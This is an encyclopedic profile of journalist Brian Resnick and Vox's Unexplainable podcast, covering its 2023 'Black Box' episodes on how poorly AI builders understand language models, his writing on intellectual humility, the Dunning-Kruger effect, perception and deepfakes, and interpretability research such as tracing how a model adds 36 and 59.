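# Brian Resnick, Vox's Unexplainable and the "Black Box" episodes on AI

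## Brian Resnick's career and the making of Unexplainable

Brian Resnick is a science journalist who worked at Vox, a US news site, first as a reporter and finally as its science and health editor. He reported mostly on psychology, space and medicine, and co-created Unexplainable, a Vox podcast about unanswered scientific questions. His connection with artificial intelligence is mainly through the podcast, which in July 2023 ran "The Black Box", two episodes about how little anyone, including the builders, understands what happens inside systems such as ChatGPT. Noam Hassenfeld, the show's host, reported and produced the episodes, and Resnick and Katherine Wells edited them.

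The "Black Box" episodes treated AI as an open question in science, much as earlier episodes of Unexplainable had treated dark matter or the sense of smell, which made it a natural subject for a science editor. Resnick helped set up that approach, which he says grew out of his years of reporting on psychology.

### From political news to science

Resnick covered general and political news before he covered science. He spent a year writing and editing for The Atlantic's website and three years at National Journal, a Washington publication on politics and policy. His 2017 biography for the ScienceWriters conference lists his jobs there as home page editor, online features reporter and staff correspondent. He also wrote two cover stories for National Journal's now-defunct weekly print magazine, according to Vox's page about him, *Brian Resnick*, and has written for Popular Mechanics, according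 to Everything Hertz's *Brian Resnick*.

By 2017 he was at Vox, writing daily stories and features on psychology, political science, space, public health, medicine and physics. According to the conference biography, he was trying to answer the question "How can we use scientific findings to help us think ..." One might expect that question from someone who had come from a politics desk, and it more or less takes the findings for granted. His later subjects as a senior reporter, some of them stranger, included the excrement that astronauts left on the moon and what it might mean for the study of life beyond Earth, structural problems in scientific institutions, and whether what people see is real. He also covered the early pandemic at length.

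In June 2018 he spent an hour on Everything Hertz, a podcast in which the researchers Dan Quintana and James Heathers discuss how science works in practice. The episode, *Science journalism (with Brian Resnick)* (2018), covers topics from headline writing to whether journalists should diagnose a president. About half an hour in, the conversation turned to how Resnick appraises the quality of research, and a few minutes later to "Stories in science that no one knows the answer to". Near the end, he was asked what he had changed his mind about. The books mentioned included *We Have No Idea*, a popular account of what physicists do not know about the universe. He was therefore already interested in open questions nearly three years before Unexplainable began.

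Resnick discussed scientific evidence in *When Scientists Get It Wrong*, broadcast in June 2021 on the US public radio programme Science Friday. He said large studies had found that perhaps 40 or 50 percent of psychology papers replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeat the work get the same result, but added that these numbers were not definitive. He was more confident that there are more wrong papers in circulation than anyone has acknowledged. He did not conclude that scientists know nothing. He argued that knowledge is hard to gain, that claims rest on different levels of evidence, and that people usually come to a scientific story partway through.

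Resnick applied this to ball lightning, a glowing sphere that people report seeing during thunderstorms and that has no settled explanation. White's *Probing patient stories–and unsettled science–without breaking trust* reports that he called it "probably real" on a panel of journalists, although the case rests on people's later accounts of fleeting experiences. A reporter who sorted claims into true and false would have had trouble expressing that degree of confidence. Resnick also told the panel that he gives both researchers and laypeople room to say when they do not know something, which presumably makes them less tempted to guess.

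### A show built around questions

Resnick told Science Friday that the replication crisis pushed him from reporting findings towards reporting their absence. Over the 2010s, many well-known results in psychology had failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. He called one response to the crisis, the Loss of Confidence Project, "a huge inspiration" for the show. The psychologist Julia Rohrer and two colleagues ran the project, which invited psychologists to declare publicly that they no longer believed one of their own findings. The original finding had to be new in some way, the doubt had to concern its central result, and the author had to accept that the fault lay in his or her own theory or methods. Thirteen researchers sent in a statement. In an anonymous survey of 316 researchers, almost half reported having lost confidence in one of their findings.

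One of them was Julia Strand, who found a small error in her code after failing to reproduce her most exciting result. That same month, her college was deciding whether to give her a permanent post. Resnick saw public value in such admissions. He also saw "good drama" in the conflict between scientists' ideals about correcting errors and careers that reward confidence.

Resnick said that when an answer collapses, the question remains, and that finding out how much is still unknown can itself be thrilling. He wanted Unexplainable to "reorient the stories around the questions", so that listeners would see why scientists often have no perfect answer. This is one founder's account of his own motives, given three months after the launch on a programme about scientific error, and Hassenfeld may have had other reasons. But Hassenfeld described the result in much the same way in *Vox’s Unexplainable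 Podcast* (2021), saying that the podcast isn't about the answers: "It's about the questions."

Vox launched Unexplainable on 10 March 2021. Hassenfeld had been a reporter and producer on Today, Explained, Vox's daily news podcast, and hosted the new show from the start. Vox names Resnick as co-creator but doesn't name the others. StationLM's *Brian Resnick* names him and Hassenfeld as co-creators. It is a machine-made index and therefore weak evidence, though the claim is consistent with the other records.

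According to Podcast Business Journal's launch notice, *NEW* (2021), Hassenfeld introduces an open question in each episode, then explains why it matters, what researchers are doing to answer it, and how an answer might change our understanding of the world. Experts and Vox reporters join him (*Podcast Review*, 2022). The first full episode, on dark matter, fits this format. Scientists don't know what makes up about 95 percent of the universe. Dark matter is part of that missing share, and telescopes can't see it directly because it doesn't absorb, reflect or emit light. Researchers around the world are searching for it by other means, and finding it would show them what holds the universe together.

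The early episodes on Megaphone, which run between 23 and 30 minutes, went on to cover the sense of smell, the interior of the Earth, and a Himalayan lake where DNA from ancient bones led scientists to a seemingly impossible conclusion. Later episodes covered ball lightning and then, in "Is a ton of psychology just ... wrong?", returned to the crisis that had set Resnick thinking. Nearly all of these topics are natural mysteries. AI is an odd addition because people built it but cannot explain it.

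Resnick was co-editor of the show, a job Vox describes as "shaping the editorial direction of the series". In narrative audio, the reporter usually does the interviews and writes the narration, while an editor helps choose the story, works on its structure through successive drafts and questions the reporter about claims that seem poorly supported. Resnick also presented stories on subjects from dark matter to love, and wrote articles for *Unexplainable*'s web page on ocean mysteries, animal mysteries and why scientists cannot agree about what life is.

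### Who made "The Black Box"

The credits for the first of the two episodes appear with Hassenfeld's *We don’t know how AI works…* (2023), the version that Today, Explained rebroadcast on 1 September 2023. Hassenfeld reads out the credits for the second at the end of the episode, which came out on 19 July 2023. Podchaser's *The Black Box* (2023) is a transcript of that second episode.

| Role | First episode | Second episode |
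|---|---|---|
| Reporting and production | Noam Hassenfeld | Noam Hassenfeld |
| Editing | Brian Resnick, Katherine Wells | Brian Resnick, Katherine Wells |
| Help with editing | Byrd Pinkerton, Meradith Hoddinott | Meradith Hoddinott |
| Fact-checking | Serena Solin, Tien Nguyen, Mandy Nguyen | Tien Nguyen |
| Mixing and sound design | Cristian Ayala | Vince Fairchild, with help from Cristian Ayala |
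| Music | Noam Hassenfeld | Noam Hassenfeld |

Resnick and Wells edited both episodes, which follow a format Resnick had helped create. He is therefore partly responsible for whether their reasoning is sound and whether they make uncertainty clear. But these lists don't show that he was the source of any particular sentence, example or conclusion. An editor may have asked for a line, softened it, or argued unsuccessfully against it, and a listener can't tell which.

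Resnick does not speak in the second episode. Hassenfeld narrates it and interviews two Vox writers, Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, about the risks of relying on AI. Vox published the article that accompanied the series under Hassenfeld's name alone. The same web page has a piece with a joint byline for Resnick and Hassenfeld, about a rule that disqualifies sprinters who start less than a tenth of a second after the gun, which suggests that Resnick would also have been credited if he had co-written the AI article. The sources for Resnick's own views on knowledge and error are therefore what he wrote and said under his own name, such as his essay on intellectual humility, the habit of recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong.

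Resnick has since left Vox. The site's page about him lists him as its former science and health editor but does not say when he left. StationLM still lists him as co-creator in its entry for a May 2026 episode. It also credits him with co-reporting and producing a September 2025 episode about Mars, which could be a repeat, later work for the show or a mistake in the index. Hassenfeld, Pinkerton, Hoddinott and Julia Longoria now make two episodes of *Unexplainable* (2021) a week, and the show had reached 258 episodes on Apple Podcasts in 2026.

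### Language models and black boxes

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm calculates which way to adjust each number to reduce the penalty, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Companies then train the model further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, to turn it into a usable assistant.

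Engineers understand this procedure because they wrote it. They did not write the numbers it produces, and the procedure does not label them. An engineer can know that a number has its present value because that value reduced the penalty, and still have no idea what the number contributes in combination with billions of others. Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who also works at the AI company Anthropic, told Hassenfeld in *Even the scientists who build AI can’t tell you how it works* that if you look inside ChatGPT, you see only millions of numbers changing a few hundred times a second. Such a system is called a "black box" because anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can explain how it works inside. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained AI system represent and do. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside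 AIs?* quotes Leo Gao, who did early work in that field at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and who wrote in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) reported on an essay published a year after Gao's remark, in which Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei admitted the same about his own company's products and noted that people outside the field are often alarmed to hear it.

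## Resnick's writing on human error, perception and fake video

Most of Resnick's writing about the limits of knowledge concerns the human mind, particularly why people so rarely notice that they are wrong. One article, from 2018, deals directly with AI, which by then could put one person's face on another person's body in a video. Psychologists have since disputed some of the research he relied on, and others have begun to test whether people who use chatbots misjudge their own abilities.

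### Intellectual humility

In his Vox essay *Intellectual humility* (2019), Resnick uses Duke University psychologist Mark Leary's definition of the term: "the recognition that the things you believe in might in fact be wrong". Intellectual humility doesn't require low self-esteem or giving in whenever somebody objects. People who score higher on humility questionnaires are more open to opposing views and more aware of when they have answered a question wrongly. They are also less likely to say they have heard of made-up events such as "Hamrick's Rebellion".

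Resnick thinks three things get in the way. People can't easily see their own errors, and when they do see them they are afraid to say so. And since nobody can be humble about everything, people have to choose which convictions to keep. (He sees no need for humility about the world being round.)

Much of his evidence comes from psychology's trouble replicating its own results. When researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments with more rigorous methods, they got the original result only about 40 percent of the time. A failed replication doesn't prove the original result false, because even a good experiment sometimes misses a real effect. But anyone who had trusted all 100 original results would have been far too confident.

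The psychologist Will Gervais co-wrote a 2012 paper in the journal *Science*. In one experiment, some participants looked at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* while others looked at a different statue. The researchers expected *The Thinker* to make people think more analytically, and so make them less inclined to report religious belief. The results matched their prediction, and journalists loved them. But the sample was tiny, and when another laboratory repeated the experiment with many more people, it found no effect. Gervais told Resnick that he could see the original data were weak. He still worried about his career and whether people would think less of his other work.

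Resnick answers that fear with research by the social psychologist Adam Fetterman, who found in a few studies that people see someone who admits an error as friendlier, and almost never as less competent. Resnick doesn't say how large the studies were or whom Fetterman asked, so this is weak evidence that scientists needn't worry. Julia Rohrer's Loss of Confidence Project had received plenty of praise by then, but its first paper contained only six admissions.

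The essay recommends some of psychology's remedies to people outside the field. Preregistration commits researchers to a study's design before they run it, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Open data lets critics redo the analysis. Resnick also wants institutions to celebrate people who admit failure. Preregistration and open data seem the stronger proposals because they constrain even researchers with no humility, while celebrating admissions of failure helps only those who already suspect they were wrong.

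Resnick concedes that the research linking humility to open-mindedness relies on self-reports, and an arrogant person may well report being humble. Tenelle Porter, a psychologist who studies humility, couldn't promise him that it gets people further than arrogance. He ends by saying that he personally believes humility is valuable, and invites readers to persuade him otherwise.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

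The best-known evidence Resnick cites that people can't see their own ignorance is the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 David Dunning and Justin Kruger, then at Cornell University, described four experiments in which students took tests of logic, grammar and humour and guessed how well they had done. According to Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), the worst quarter in some of the experiments scored around the 10th percentile but thought they were around the 60th. The best quarter often guessed too low. Dunning and Kruger argued that judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing one, so people who are bad at logic can't tell that their reasoning is bad.

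In *An expert on human blind spots gives advice on how to think* (2019), David Dunning told Resnick that people misread the Dunning-Kruger effect as a fact about stupid people, when it affects everyone sooner or later. He had also found that beginners don't start out overconfident but quickly become so. Resnick asked how to make people more comfortable with admitting ignorance, and Dunning, after 30 years of research, said he didn't know.

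Critics argue that statistics alone can produce much of the pattern. Suppose every student guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter are at percentile 12.5 on average, so they guess 52.5 points too high. The top quarter are at 87.5, so they guess 22.5 points too low. A graph would look a lot like Dunning and Kruger's, even though no student has more insight than any other.

Luck adds to the effect. Test scores depend partly on chance, so the bottom quarter includes some people who had a bad day and whose guesses reflect their usual ability. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that scores have a minimum and a maximum, so someone who got almost nothing right can hardly guess too low.

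*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) controlled for luck by measuring skill in a separate block of trials. The pattern remained, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and the error in people's estimates of their own scores. But when the researchers separated the possible causes statistically, performance accounted for nearly all of the pattern and people's ability to judge themselves for almost none. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reports little sign of the effect in another field.

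Dunning told Nautilus that the standard corrections for regression to the mean weaken the effect only a little. He also objects to separating skill from self-judgement, because in real life the same expertise helps with both. Two critics, Gignac and Zajenkowski, reported in 2020 that people misjudged their intelligence equally badly at every level, but *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this result probably came from how they recoded participants' answers. An article in The Psychologist defending the effect lists medical residents, gun owners and tournament chess players among the groups in which researchers have found it.

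Resnick described a pattern that researchers keep finding in many kinds of test. Critics dispute the explanation he gave for it, that people's lack of skill keeps them from noticing it. His broader point doesn't depend on that explanation, since the critics also think that people judge their own performance poorly.

### Naive realism, "Yanny or Laurel" and "the dress"

Naive realism is the feeling that one's perception of the world is simply the truth. Resnick illustrates it with an audio clip that spread online in 2018, in which a robotic voice says "Laurel" but many people hear "Yanny". What a person hears depends on the loudspeakers, any hearing loss and their expectations, but few listeners felt they were interpreting anything. Chris Chabris, who co-wrote a book on the limits of perception, told Resnick that people "sometimes confuse effortlessness with accuracy".

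In a 2020 article, *“Reality” is constructed by your brain*, Resnick explained "the dress", a badly lit photograph from 2015 that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. The light that reaches the eye depends on an object's colour and on the lighting, so the brain has to allow for the lighting. Pascal Wallisch, a neuroscientist at New York University, thinks that people made different assumptions about the lighting in the photograph. People who assume daylight, which contains a lot of blue, discount the blue and see white and gold, while those who assume artificial light see blue and black. In Wallisch's online survey of 13,000 people, early risers, who have presumably seen more daylight, were more likely than night owls to see white and gold. He admits that sleeping habits are a crude measure of lifetime exposure to daylight, and another vision scientist told Resnick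 that other factors must matter too.

The same article describes a brain-scanning study by Patrick Cavanagh and colleagues. They compared an object that really moves diagonally with an illusion in which an object moves straight up and down but appears to drift diagonally, even to people who know how the trick works. The two produced different patterns of activity in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, but similar patterns in the frontal lobes, which suggests that the mistake arises after the early stages of vision. The study had only nine participants, though Cavanagh's team scanned each one ten times. Resnick notes that other illusions do seem to fool the visual cortex.

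Resnick then moves to politics and prejudice, a much bigger step, though one with some experimental support. In 2006 Emily Balcetis and Dunning had people play a game in which farm animals earned points and sea creatures lost them, then showed them a drawing that could be either a horse or a seal. Players who stood to win by seeing a horse saw one. But Resnick concedes that illusions and political thinking involve different brain processes, so "the dress" is at best an analogy for political disagreement. Wallisch saw the same mechanism at work all over society, and when Resnick asked whether his own assumptions were colouring that perception, he said "of course".

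Vox lists a later article by Resnick, "The internet peaked with 'the dress,' and then it unraveled", whose subheading describes the photograph as marking "the splintering of our shared reality".

### Fake video and false memory

Resnick's most direct writing on AI is *We're underestimating the mind-warping potential of fake video*. *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories* (2018) records that Vox published it on 20 April 2018. Free software could already put an actress's face on another woman's body, and that month BuzzFeed had used the same tool to fit the comedian Jordan Peele's mouth to an old video of Barack Obama. Resnick worried that people would misremember past events, in addition to other journalists' concern that people would no longer be able to tell what was happening in the world.

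His main evidence is a 2010 survey by the online magazine Slate, which showed each reader several photographs of real events and one of five fakes. About 1,000 readers saw a doctored picture of Obama shaking hands with Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then president of Iran. Around 21 percent of them said they remembered seeing it, and another 25 percent remembered the handshake but not the photograph. Across all five fakes, half of the participants believed the event had happened. The psychologist Steven Frenda and his colleagues analysed the data further and found that people more often falsely remembered events that suited their politics. Conservatives were more likely to remember the handshake, and liberals to remember George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball player during Hurricane Katrina.

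Some readers may have guessed, or pretended to be well informed, since all the other pictures were genuine. Frenda answered that pretending can distort memory, because people sometimes come to believe their own exaggerations. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the 21 percent had a false memory when they answered.

The article's account of memory explains why a fake might stay in people's memories. People reconstruct events when they remember them. Resnick compares this to a video editor on a millisecond deadline, who splices in whatever is handy, including things learned since the event. People who watch a film of a car accident remember a worse crash if the questioner says that the cars "smashed" instead of "hit". People also lose track of where they learned something, so they may remember a story from a disreputable website as coming from CNN. Confidence is not a reliable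 sign of accuracy. Researchers interviewed thousands of Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001, followed up over ten years, and found that the details of people's memories changed while they remained sure of them.

Most of these habits are useful. In Resnick's interview about the fake news of 2016, the psychologist Roddy Roediger said that updating a poor memory from someone who seems to remember well helps people perhaps 90 percent of the time. It fails when the other person is wrong, and social media exposes people to many more people's memories. Resnick's example is a group of Reddit users who insisted that they had seen a 1990s film called *Shazaam*, which doesn't exist, and confirmed one another's memories of it.

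In 2018 Resnick noted twice that nobody had tested whether AI-made video implants false memories. Elizabeth Loftus, who pioneered the study of false memory in the 1990s, and her colleague Linda Levine suspected that such video would be more powerful than a photograph. Resnick also reported that critics thought claims about implanting whole childhood memories were overblown, and he wrote that the worst might not happen because people might learn to spot fakes or platforms might ban them.

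Loftus has since helped run the missing experiment with MIT's Media Lab. They found that AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images could double the rate of false memories, according to Longreads (2026). That supports the guess Resnick reported, at least in the short term. His larger fear, that fewer people will agree on the facts of history in 40 years, is still a guess.

The article treats AI as a tool that lets some people deceive others. Resnick doesn't discuss how the software works or whether its makers understand it, which became the subject of "The Black Box" five years later.

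### Chatbots and self-assessment

The humility essay doesn't discuss AI, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. The most natural inference from Chabris's remark about effortlessness is that a reader might mistake the ease of reading a chatbot's fluent prose for understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment with 301 people that gives this some support. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, but no better at telling which were right.

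In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024; published in a journal in October 2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested how accurately people judge their own performance. In their first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 12.98 right and thought they had got 16.5. In a second study, the researchers added a group without AI and promised everyone a small bonus for guessing their own score accurately.

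| Second study | People | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised people's scores by almost four points, and their guesses of their scores rose with them. People overestimated their scores by practically the same amount with or without ChatGPT, but the title of the university's release, HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the error to AI.

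Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared among people who used ChatGPT. In their statistical model, weaker performers were no longer worse at judging themselves. In a simple comparison, the lowest quarter still overestimated themselves more than the highest, but the difference was about half as large as in the group without AI. Scores with ChatGPT were also closer together, which leaves less difference in skill to measure. In the first study, 145 of the 246 participants had relied heavily on the chatbot, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

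People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only about 0.2. How much people overestimate also depends on the chatbot. Fernandes and colleagues used a May 2024 version of ChatGPT that got 13.65 of the 20 questions right on its own. Someone who copied answers from a much stronger model today and guessed that they had scored 17 might well be guessing too low.

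A chatbot may mislead people about how much they have learned. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared several designs and found that students who used a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimate the time AI saves them. Across three experiments with 2,691 participants, they expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5.

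Koch expects people to judge themselves better when they have an independent check on their ability, such as expertise in the subject or outside feedback. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They had 704 people practise fractions, most with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it.

The researchers tried two ways of getting people who had the assistant to do more of the work themselves. Giving some participants more points for a correct answer if they had asked for less help made no detectable difference. Others saw messages between exercises that told them how much help they had requested and what that might mean for their skills. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on the later test by about half. Resnick had argued that people need outside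 help to see their own blind spots, and here short messages about people's own behaviour were enough to change it.

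## The first episode, July 2023: what AI's makers do not understand

Vox released the 35-minute episode "The Black Box: Even AI's creators don't understand it" on 12 July 2023. Vox told listeners that researchers "can't explain precisely how it works or how it might evolve". Hassenfeld's companion article, *Even the scientists who build AI can’t tell you how it works*, draws on an interview with Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic. The main claim has held up. Researchers can now follow a commercial language model through some short tasks but still can't explain most of what it does.

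### Bowman on the inside of ChatGPT

Bowman told Hassenfeld that "we just have no idea what any of it means", referring to the millions of changing numbers inside ChatGPT. A neuron in a network like ChatGPT's is a unit that combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Part of the trouble is that researchers "don't have the concepts that map onto these neurons", as Bowman said in a passage that ArnoldIT's *When Wizards Flail* (2023) quotes from the article. Later that year Anthropic described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a combination that no ordinary word covers.

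Companies can train a model without having the concepts to explain how it works. When they train it on people's ratings, Bowman said, they make an "entire response more likely because the user liked it". Nobody has to identify which part of the answer was good, or what in the network produced it. He compared this to clipping a tree into shape, which a gardener can do without knowing anything about the tree's biology.

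In the article, Bowman named two big unknowns for researchers: what these systems are doing and how to steer them reliably. Looking back on the episode a week later, Hassenfeld gave a different pair, saying that experts often don't understand "how these systems work, or what they might be able to do", according to Podchaser's transcript.

Those last two are separate problems, though people often confuse them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg points out that someone can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how the plant works. The gardener can still predict that tomatoes will grow. Weather forecasters have the opposite problem. They know the physics of air and water but can't say whether it will rain on a given day six weeks from now. Researchers had both problems with language models.

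### AlphaGo

The episode also discussed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo contrasts with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second and look up to 12 moves ahead, but "everyone knew what it was doing", according to OODA Loop's *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem*, a summary of a New York Times article. Deep Blue's makers had programmed that ability into it directly.

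AlphaGo also searched ahead, but it used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. The networks had learned to do this from human games and from playing against themselves. In the second game against Lee, some commentators at first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake. The engineers could confirm that AlphaGo rated the move highly, but they couldn't point to a rule that explained why, because nobody had written one.

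Kelsey Piper also appeared in the episode. When she returned the following week, she described the appeal of a program that finds a winning move "that no Go master would ever have thought of". Hassenfeld then cited AlphaGo as a case where people had followed advice that looked wrong to them.

Trusting such advice can be a mistake even in Go, where it is safer because every game ends with a clear winner. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats top professionals easily. He used a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. Little in KataGo's long record of superhuman play had suggested that it could lose that way.

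### Abilities nobody had predicted

Bowman set out the technical version of his argument in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper that he discussed on Pushkin's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* a month before the Vox episode. He argues that models get predictably more capable as companies spend more on them, but that specific important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a by-product of that spending. These are two of the paper's eight points, and they look contradictory.

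Both can be true because researchers are predicting an average. The penalty −log *p*, averaged over a large amount of text, falls smoothly as the model, the data and the computing budget grow, and developers can plot much of the curve in advance. They can't tell from the curve whether the next model will be able to do long addition.

Bowman's example was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which was bad at some kinds of arithmetic. After a few months, users noticed that it did better if they got it to reason aloud. Eventually they found that adding the words "let's think step by step" was enough. GPT-3 might get 125 + 467 wrong without those words, but with them it would add the ones (5 + 7 = 12, carry 1), then the tens (2 + 6 + 1 = 9), then the hundreds (1 + 4 = 5), and very often get the right answer, 592. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so writing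 down intermediate results lets it do more computation and use those results as input.

Takeshi Kojima and colleagues measured the effect in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). On one set of arithmetic word problems, a later version of GPT-3 went from 17.7 to 78.7 percent correct. Bowman said the people who built GPT-3 "did not know this was a possibility".

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that surprises of this kind are partly a product of how people score the tests. Suppose a three-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, while one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time scores about 73 percent. Steady improvement on individual digits then looks like a sudden jump in the ability to do sums. This is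 a good reason to distrust some graphs of "emerging" abilities, but it doesn't explain the case of GPT-3, where the released model already had the ability and nobody had yet found the words that brought it out.

Short trials of a chatbot are therefore poor evidence either way. Bowman borrowed a comparison of chatbots to improv actors, who go along with whatever scene their partner sets up. If a user hints that the chatbot is conscious, it may reply as if it were. A user who sees it fumble one simple story may also decide too quickly that it is stupid.

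Bowman wanted regulators to consider standard tests for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping a layperson build a biological weapon. He and his interviewer, Jacob Goldstein, both saw that a test before release can miss an ability that somebody unlocks three months later. Bowman compared the situation to "playing with fire", on a scale he wasn't sure anyone had seen outside things like nuclear weapons. When Goldstein asked whether the possible benefits of AI still outweighed the dangers, Bowman said "probably", if people were careful.

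### AI as a scientific mystery

Unexplainable ran a three-part series on the origins of life in March 2023, and episodes on dreams and animal grief in the weeks before "The Black Box", its July episode on AI. Other science programmes have also treated AI as something not yet understood. On Radiolab in 2025, the philosopher Stephen Cave called it extraordinary that, with AI systems, "we don't really know what they are".

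Resnick's lists of mysteries gave AI little prominence, if they included it at all. Vox's page for the show has six such lists with his byline, one shared with Byrd Pinkerton. Four are each about a single topic (the ocean, animals, pregnancy and parenting, and life on Earth). The other two are general, and the longer one advertises questions about what the universe is made of, how to define death and where dogs came from. None of the six mentions AI in its headline or subheading.

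The comparison with dark matter is only half right. Physicists can't examine a sample of dark matter, but a company's researchers can read every number in their model, run the same sentence through it a thousand times, or change one number and see what happens. Neuroscientists have nothing like that access to a living brain. AI researchers have the data but lack an explanation of it.

AI also differs from dark matter in that somebody chose to release it. A listener who thinks of both as mysteries of nature may forget to ask why a company sells a product it can't explain. Companies also cause some of the ignorance on purpose. According to Scientific American, developers often hide a model or its training data to protect their intellectual property, and researchers don't fully understand even the systems whose parts are all open to view. An outside scientist studying ChatGPT faces both problems.

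### Objections to "nobody knows"

Many people object that engineers know perfectly well how language models work, because they wrote the training procedure, chose the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) and can inspect the result. A writer for IBM who had taken as little maths as possible in college set out to understand language models and concluded that, despite the "black box" label, "we actually can see inside".

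Bowman accepted all of this on Pushkin's programme, but denied that it amounts to an explanation. He said one could explain that this word makes that number bigger, which makes another number smaller, and "keep saying that for twenty years". The description would then be complete, but one still wouldn't know where the system was reliable. In an interview with Persuasion, David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the insides of neural networks, reduced the missing explanation to the questions of what information the network has and what information it uses. Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Lawfare that a trained model is a bit like a trained horse that stops for no obvious reason, because the rider can ask it why, but "it might whinny at you".

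The objection does count against the phrase "no idea what any of it means", and some of the best evidence comes from Bowman. In the Pushkin interview he described experiments in which a model reads a story about people walking around a house. Researchers could use the activity of its neurons to map the house, including which room led to which. They could also find the part that placed a character called Susan in the living room and flip it from positive to negative, and the story would continue as though she weren't there. So researchers in 2023 had some idea what parts of it meant. But Bowman also said that the tools were crude and that the maps turned into a mess on harder material, so "very little idea" would have been accurate.

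Another complaint is that "nobody knows" makes software sound like sorcery. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) compares using a chatbot to summoning a genie with a magic word, and recommends scientific explanation as a remedy. Campaigners find the mystery useful. The forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* suggests "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" as a message to the public, in the hope that alarm will build support for regulation. Its author defends the term by saying that the models are black boxes "relative to us". That seems right, but the slogan omits this qualification. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called it an "indisputable truth" that the companies don't know "exactly why or how" their models work, which is also correct, largely because of the word "exactly".

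Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, told lawmakers in 2023 that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. According to If Anyone Builds It, the firm persuaded Yann LeCun, then the head of Meta's AI research, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and a dozen others to sign a statement that included the claim. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" it. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true.

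If Anyone Builds It campaigns against developing superhuman AI, which is a motive for picking embarrassing examples. But Casado's admission went against his firm's interests. Like Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have acknowledged that the field doesn't understand its current systems.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can now explain how a model does a simple sum, and that explanation is a good way to test the episode's claim. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, completes "36+59=" without writing out any working.

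Single neurons were little use for this, for the reason Bowman gave. The researchers instead trained a second network to re-express what the neurons do in terms of "features", patterns that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing. In simplified form, they approximated the output *y* of each layer of neurons as

*y* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* measures how strongly the matching feature is active. There are about 30 million features, but only a small fraction are active at any one point in a text, so nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers can often name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. Lindsey's team then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the later ones and drew the result as a diagram.

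For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two main parallel routes. In the first, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a total of roughly 92. In the second, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5", much like an entry in a memorised addition table. The routes then join to produce Claude's answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

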